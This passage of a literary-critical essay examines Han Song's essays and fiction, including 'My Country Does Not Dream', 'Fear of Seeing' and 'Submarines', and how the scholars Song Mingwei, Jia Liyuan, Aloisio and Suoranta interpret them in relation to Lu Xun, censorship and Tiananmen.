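Han's list then changes abruptly. As he writes, a famous pianist is in disgrace, a former vice-minister is on trial for taking 65 million yuan in bribes, and a villager has killed two people in a land dispute and then himself. A gas explosion in Shenyang has left more than fifty people dead or injured. The property giant Evergrande is struggling to pay its debts. Two online salespeople have sold 10.6 billion and 8.2 billion yuan of goods in one night, while 600 million people in China earn about 1,000 yuan a month, according to a survey he cites. Han draws no conclusion from these events and then asks how science fiction has described such a place.

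There is a good case for reading the essay as irony. Han says that recent stories display "infinite possibilities", but his examples are very similar, and most of them project present policy into space. Heads of state-owned companies settle disputes between aliens, political commissars command fleets of starships, Spring Festival is celebrated across infinite space and time, and the Chinese lead humanity through a disaster from space. The earlier visions of China he names include two that a writer who simply wanted to praise the country would be unlikely to choose. In Zhang Ran's "Ether", simple technology replaces sensitive words so that everything seems normal and wonderful, and in Chan Koonchung's *The Fat Years*, more than a billion people live happily without having to think.

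Han ends by asking whether science fiction will sink into a war game of robots and monsters that looks profound but is shallow, whether it will lose its vitality as society ages, and whether it will fall silent in a real war. Perhaps, he says, it doesn't need Lu Xun's scepticism or his hope to guide people forward, and can be content with amusing itself and trying to become coarse and spiteful. Han is one of Lu Xun's heirs, so he probably doesn't mean this as a recommendation.

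But the essay's gratitude to the Party for the genre's rise is harder to dismiss. Han says that without Deng's reforms, China might have resembled North Korea or India, or at best Egypt or South Africa. He is partly right about the genre, since its revival after 1978 did depend on a change of policy. He also described himself to Basu as a "staunch nationalist at heart" long before officials took much interest in science fiction. And he published the essay in a scholarly journal in Hong Kong, where he could probably have left the praise out.

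The two readings are compatible if they apply to different things. Han thanks the Party for the reforms that fed him and let him write, but he is uneasy about the later enthusiasm for the genre, with officials at nearly every major convention and heroes who begin to resemble them. He reports with apparent pride that 220 Chinese works were translated into other languages in 2020 alone. But he worries about whether a genre with so many patrons can still describe a reality that those patrons would prefer to leave out.

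### After 2022

China's science fiction boom has continued, with the industry taking in 108.96 billion yuan in 2024, according to the Global Times' *AI possibly replacing writers in 10-20 years* (2025). On a panel that Science and Technology Daily excerpted in January 2026, Liu Cixin argued that American science fiction had lost its vigour as it turned from the stars to race, gender and what technology does to people. He wanted Chinese writers to look further away in time and space. This is one way to stay ahead of reality, since current events won't overtake a story set ten million years from now. In 2000, Han had asked writers to come back to Earth, where events can overtake their stories.

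Some science fiction creators now use generative AI for scripts, storyboards and video, according to Xinhua's *From imagined worlds to immersive experiences, AI reshapes China's sci-fi landscape* (2026), a report from Chengdu Science Fiction Week. Chen Yuan, who won a prize there, gave an AI system hand-drawn designs and photographs of mountains in western Sichuan to depict a ruined Earth.

After Han was diagnosed with dementia, he began using DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, to help him write stories. He told The New York Times in 2025 that it had disheartened him at first because it sometimes wrote better stories than he did. He now sees it as just a tool, although three years earlier he had suspected that technology was becoming a form of life.

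## How Song Mingwei and other scholars use the essays

Song Mingwei came to Han's work through Liu Cixin. He told The Wire China that while waiting for the last volume of *Three-Body*, he read around 500 stories by Liu's contemporaries to find out whether Liu was working alone. The 2010 conference in Shanghai, where Han and Fei Dao spoke, was one of two events that led him to turn this hobby into research. Song has written about Han several times since, but relies much more on the fiction than on the essays.

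### What Song quotes

In March 2013, *Science Fiction Studies* printed Song's article "Variations on Utopia in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction" in the same issue as Han's essay on modernization. Song discussed China's rise, the myth of its high-speed development and the dream of using technology to go beyond the human. Han writes about these subjects too, but of Han's works, Song lists only fiction.

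Song (2015), in *After 1989*, again drew on the fiction alone. He argues that the New Wave grew out of disillusionment after the democracy movement in Tiananmen Square ended. One of his examples is Han's 2010 story "Rebirth Bricks", in which builders recycle the ruins of the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, including human remains, into bricks with artificial intelligence. The bricks become a Chinese success story and later house colonists on other planets, still carrying the whispering and weeping of the dead. Suoranta adds that an architect in the story mixes wheat straw into the rubble and that the result wins praise at a European art biennial. A real architect, Liu Jiakun, made bricks from rubble and straw after the earthquake, so Han invented less than a foreign reader might suppose.

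Song sets out the best-known theory about Han's work in his 2016 article on representing the invisible. He cites five of Han's nonfiction pieces there: the report on the 2010 conference, the essay on anxiety about reality from the same year, the preface to *Subway*, the 2012 afterword and a remark in a 2014 collection of stories. He doesn't cite the 2004 essay on absurdity, the 2013 essay with its "alien entities" or *Imagination Manifesto*, and these omissions include Han's best-known essay.

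Song wrote the article in English, and Lu Cheng translated it into Chinese for *Twenty-First Century*, which printed Han's Sinotopia essay six years later. In 2016, *The Oxford Handbook of Modern Chinese Literatures* published an English chapter by Song with almost the same title and probably much the same argument. Song's 2023 book on the genre has the same title as Han's story "Fear of Seeing".

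### From a hidden army to a hidden reality

Song begins with Fei Dao's comparison of science fiction to a hidden army on a moor. He emphasizes its ending, in which people in the future dig up a mysterious, unfinished weapon there but have forgotten who forged it and fought with it.

For Song, the image first describes the genre's position. Critics hardly noticed science fiction for most of the twentieth century, and even its own authors lost sight of it, as each generation forgot the last and had to invent the genre again. He then turns to the buried weapon, which exists now but will be visible only to people in the future. This leads him to ask whether present-day reality also has a part that nobody can see and only science fiction can represent.

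The step depends on two meanings of "invisible", but whether critics ignore a kind of writing doesn't determine whether it reveals anything new. Liu had won the Hugo Award, the best-known international prize for science fiction, a year before the article appeared, so the genre was no longer hidden in the way Fei Dao had described. The question about reality is still a good one, but Song needs a theory to answer it.

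Song Mingwei draws on Seo-Young Chu, a Korean American scholar who revised Darko Suvin's definition of science fiction. In 1979, Suvin defined the genre by cognitive estrangement, in which an author uses a reasoned invention to make the familiar strange. In *Do Metaphors Dream of Literal Sleep?* (2010), Chu argues that science fiction imitates real things, as realism does, but chooses things that are themselves hard to grasp. An economy that a billion people keep running without seeing how it works is harder to describe than a table, for example. To depict such things, science fiction has to imitate more intensely than realism does, and it treats metaphors as facts. Following Chu, Song reads Han as accurately depicting a China that is already strange, whereas Suvin would say that Han makes ordinary China look strange.

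Song supports this with Han's 2010 statement that China's reality is more science-fictional than science fiction. He writes that Han "may" be pointing out that science fiction simply represents China's reality. In the next sentence he drops the "may" and says the remark shows that Han does not write in metaphors or symbols and that his works expose a cold reality.

The line puts reality ahead of fiction, which doesn't imply that science fiction sees China better than realism does. It could just as well mean that science fiction fails to keep up with China. Han's 2014 remark is no easier to reconcile with Song's reading, because Han says there that science fiction lets him dream of more worlds, which is different from copying this one. Song takes the remark to mean that science fiction goes beyond the possibilities that reality offers. Within about a page, then, Song says that the genre both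 reproduces reality and exceeds it, and he doesn't explain when it does which.

Song does not need the sentence for his theory, since he could base it on Chu and on the stories, but it suggests that Han agrees. The 2010 essay is a suitable source. It appeared in *Nanfang wentan*, one of several literary journals that took up science fiction after the Shanghai conference, so Han was probably writing for the critics who had just discovered him.

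### The sleepwalkers and the fog

Song tests the theory on two stories that Han wrote around 2002. It fits "My Country Does Not Dream" well. Lu Xun's generation described the Chinese as asleep and wanted to wake them, and Han turns that metaphor into a plot. Buses carry sleepwalkers to their night's work. Teachers teach pupils and officers supervise dissidents, all of them asleep. By day everyone is so tired that they need pills from a state factory that used to make tanks and artillery.

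A young reporter, Xiao Ji, discovers all this with the help of an American intelligence agent. He follows his wife, an actress, to a hotel where she has to serve an old man he recognizes from television as one of the country's leaders. The leader explains that microwaves sent out with the evening news cause the sleepwalking, and that sleepwalkers work, spend and get along better. He says proudly that sleepwalking has awakened 1.3 billion Chinese. Song hears a mocking echo of Lu Xun in this boast and points out that the sleepwalkers are living in someone else's dream.

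"Invisible" is a fair word for what Xiao Ji finds, since the leaders hide it, the citizens sleep through it and no newspaper could print it. But the story does not support the claim that Han writes without metaphor, because no government makes people sleepwalk with microwaves. The microwaves stand for real exhaustion, secrecy and growth at people's expense. Song accepts this elsewhere in the article, where he says that readers can take the stories as metaphors for reality in light of China's present political culture. As a compromise, he also suggests that Han's fiction is connected to Chinese reality by metonymy as well as metaphor, meaning that the scientific fantasy takes the place of a reality that realism cannot show.

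In "Fear of Seeing," a baby is born with ten eyes on its forehead, and its parents are frightened but also curious about what it sees. A scientist connects its brain to a screen. They expect to see the bedroom, but the screen shows grey fog that thickens and thins and never clears. After long research, the scientist concludes that the baby sees the world as it truly is, formless and unreal. The parents begin to wonder about their new flat, furniture and jobs, and about who produces the everyday scene they had believed in.

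Song connects the parents' last question to the techniques that those in power use to manage what Chinese people see. This reading is possible, but the scientist's conclusion applies to the whole world. If everything solid is an illusion, neither realism nor the censors have left out anything in particular. A Buddhist could accept the fog without reading it as a comment on the Communist Party.

Song himself suggests that *Subway* may finally defeat its own aim of grasping reality and leave the reader with a sense of nothingness. So "the invisible" covers both facts that somebody is hiding and an emptiness behind all facts. The essays, above all the preface to *Subway* with its remark about information that other people overlook, give good support for the first meaning but much less for the second.

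Song Mingwei coined the term. He also uses it for the extra dimensions of space in Liu Cixin's novels and the migrant workers in Chen Qiufan's, so he did not make it to fit Han alone. Han supplied the title about seeing, and he has spent his career among things that most people don't get to see.

### Lu Xun's heir

Fei Dao, whose image opens Song's argument, is also one of Han's main interpreters, writing under his real name, Jia Liyuan. His article "Gloomy China" appeared in Chinese in 2011 and in English in 2013, in the same issue as Han's essay and Song's article. Because the Chinese version came two years before "alien entities", Jia must have formed his view of Han from earlier texts such as the *Manifesto*.

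Jia depends on the essays more than Song does. He reads them as a clear statement of what is hidden in the fiction, and he places Han in the May Fourth tradition "of cultural criticism and enlightenment", a phrase Suoranta quotes. The cultural criticism is easy to find in Han's remarks on cunning, meanness and a new ignorance. Lu Xun could have written them, since he also blamed his countrymen's habits of mind for much of their misery.

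Enlightenment fits Han less well, because he seems to share Lu Xun's view of what is wrong with Chinese culture but little of his hope that it can be changed. Lu Xun ended "A Madman's Diary" (1918) with a call to save the children from a culture that eats people. Song points out that in *Subway* a dying man reverses the line and begs the children to save him, and infants answer with jeering laughter. Suoranta finds a similar loss of hope when he compares Han's "Submarines" with Lu Xun's "My Old Home" (1921). Lu Xun's narrator hopes that his nephew and a peasant's son will stay friends, while Han's city children find the migrants' children disturbing and swim away.

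Jia believes the essays are plainer than the fiction, which is true of the *Manifesto* but not of the essays in general. In the story "My Country Does Not Dream," Han makes accusations against the country's leaders that go far beyond anything in his essays, and the Sinotopia essay is as hard to decode as many of his stories. Han publishes essays and fiction under the same censorship, and he can post a story online if no publisher will take it. So a critic can't assume that an essay will explain what a story means.

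Aloisio (2020), in *Les Mémoires hérétiques*, notes that several important researchers on science fiction in China also write it, among them Wu Yan, Xia Jia, Chen Qiufan and Han. Wu Yan's anthology of the best science fiction of 2010 contains both Han's report on the Shanghai conference and Fei Dao's talk about the hidden army. When Song quotes the two men in support of one argument, he is quoting colleagues who appeared together at the same event. Their agreement is therefore not independent evidence for the argument, though they may well be right.

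### Trauma and testimony

In *Les Mémoires hérétiques* ("Heretical Records"), his doctoral thesis at Aix-Marseille University, Aloisio calls Chinese science fiction "post-traumatic" throughout its history. He finds a disaster before each revival of the genre: the foreign invasions of the late empire, the war with Japan and the civil war, the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution, and the Tiananmen massacre of 1989. After the earlier disasters, reformers or the state launched a drive to modernize China and promoted science fiction to serve it.

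This adds a cause to Han's own history of revivals and silences by explaining why the country kept launching such drives. But almost any year in modern Chinese history comes after some disaster, so the pattern would be hard to disprove. Aloisio also uses the word "trauma" for both 1989 and the earlier disasters, though they affected the genre differently. Before 1989, the genre returned because people in power or close to it wanted science to make China strong. In the 1990s, Aloisio argues, it returned because writers had lost their illusions about those in power.

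Han joined the student demonstrations in Wuhan in 1989. Aloisio reports from a 2018 interview that after the massacre, when street protest was no longer possible, Han turned to science fiction to express what revolted him. In an email, Han told Aloisio that the massacre "may" have led directly or indirectly to the flourishing of science fiction in the 1990s, and that the disillusion it brought shows to some degree in his work. Aloisio uses the word "trauma" where Han uses "disillusion". The difference matters because disillusion implies that a writer knows what he has stopped believing, whereas trauma suggests an injury that affects him whether or not he knows it.

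Aloisio's own account of Han's youth makes it hard to trace the darkness of his fiction to the 1989 massacre. In 1982, Han wrote several stories for a national school competition, and Aloisio describes them as already dark, pessimistic and strange. A teacher told him they were unsuitable. Han gave in and wrote a story about a spaceship that takes pandas to the Moon, and it won a prize in Chongqing. So the massacre probably gave Han new subjects for a pessimism he already had.

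Han's writing is better described as testimony, and he comes close to saying so himself. He told an interviewer that he writes news by day and fiction by night, and that this may also mean whatever he could not put into the news goes into the fiction. Aloisio develops the idea through 49 of Han's stories and novels, arguing that Han writes down events the Party has erased or falsified and records present-day China in case it is erased or falsified too.

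Aloisio acknowledges that the question of his thesis emerged from several hours of conversation with Han, and that he then searched Han's writings for what they had discussed. A reader who searches 49 works for a theme that the author has just described to him will very probably find it. This objection applies less to Aloisio's earlier article on Han's theoretical essays and stories, because Han wrote those essays without knowing what Aloisio would ask.

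Han's fiction is harder to interpret where he says nothing openly. In *La science-fiction comme allégorie du massacre de la place Tian'anmen*, Aloisio (2023) reads the story "The Dark Chamber" as an allegory of the massacre, citing many parallels between its plot and the events of 1989. A Shanghai publisher printed the story in a collection, so if Han did mean Tiananmen, he hid it well enough to get past the censors, which also makes the allegory hard to prove. The interviews make this reading more likely, since they show that he had the massacre in mind and believed it had affected his fiction.

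In his thesis, Aloisio also warns that the interest of Western scholars like himself in politics may show an "orientalist" bias, which reduces Chinese science fiction to a criticism of dictatorial China for the benefit of the free West. Talking to Han partly protected him from this bias, because Han plainly shared his political questions. Song avoids the problem differently. In *A Topology of Hope*, Song (2022) discusses stories by Han and others that mix utopia and dystopia, but states that he does not intend to illustrate interventions "in the political sense".

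### Home-made submarines

Suoranta lists none of the essays among his sources. In "Submarines", migrant workers who have lost their fields to local governments and property developers come to a city on the Yangtze and live in submarines they have built. A group of city children dive into the filthy river and meet the workers' children, who have somehow adapted to life underwater. One city child shows off by listing makes of car, and a migrant child replies with a list of fish. The city children are uneasy because their teachers have told them the fish in the Yangtze are extinct. Later a fire destroys the submarines while the whole city looks on, and the migrants never come back.

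Suoranta contrasts the story with "nature-deficit disorder", the American journalist Richard Louv's name for the harm children suffer when they grow up out of touch with nature. Adults who hold this view like to recall their own childhoods outdoors. Han's narrator starts in the same way, but he remembers a river covered in stinking rubbish, which he calls a "lovely sight". The migrant children do know nature, but their bodies have had to change to survive in dirty water. In Suoranta's reading, there is no clean nature to return to, and the poor have to adapt to damage that richer people can regret from a distance.

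Suoranta also starts from a different criticism of Suvin, that of Simon Spiegel, another theorist of the genre, who holds that science fiction usually makes strange things look normal. Suoranta finds that Han does this only halfway. People in the city explain the submarines by rumour, but the narrator then makes the submarines stranger again by comparing them to wisps of cloud and a pack of hungry wolves. Readers can check this against the text of the story, whereas to follow Chu's approach they must first agree that China really is as strange as the fiction, which is partly a matter of opinion.

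Suoranta cites Song's idea of an invisible social reality with approval, but he declines to call "Submarines" science fiction realism, because critics define that term so broadly that it could cover nearly all literary science fiction in China today. "The invisible" may also become too broad a category once it includes sleepwalkers, fog, migrant workers and extra dimensions.

Suoranta quotes Han on the limits of human knowledge in a note, but the comment he uses in his main argument comes from a 2014 interview with Chiara Cigarini. In the interview, Han said that the Western world is like the alien, but that the Chinese are also like aliens and are becoming monsters who eat their environment, their culture and their people. Suoranta cites this to show that Han had Lu Xun's cannibals in mind, not to settle what the submarines mean.

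His caution is justified, because the story, unlike the 2013 essay, does not treat technology as foreign. The city people look for signs of foreign help or inspiration from Jules Verne and find none. Peasants have made the vessels out of scrap metal, fibreglass and plywood and painted them with their own jokes. The foreign machines in the story are the Hondas and Buicks on shore, which belong to the world of the people who watch the submarines burn.
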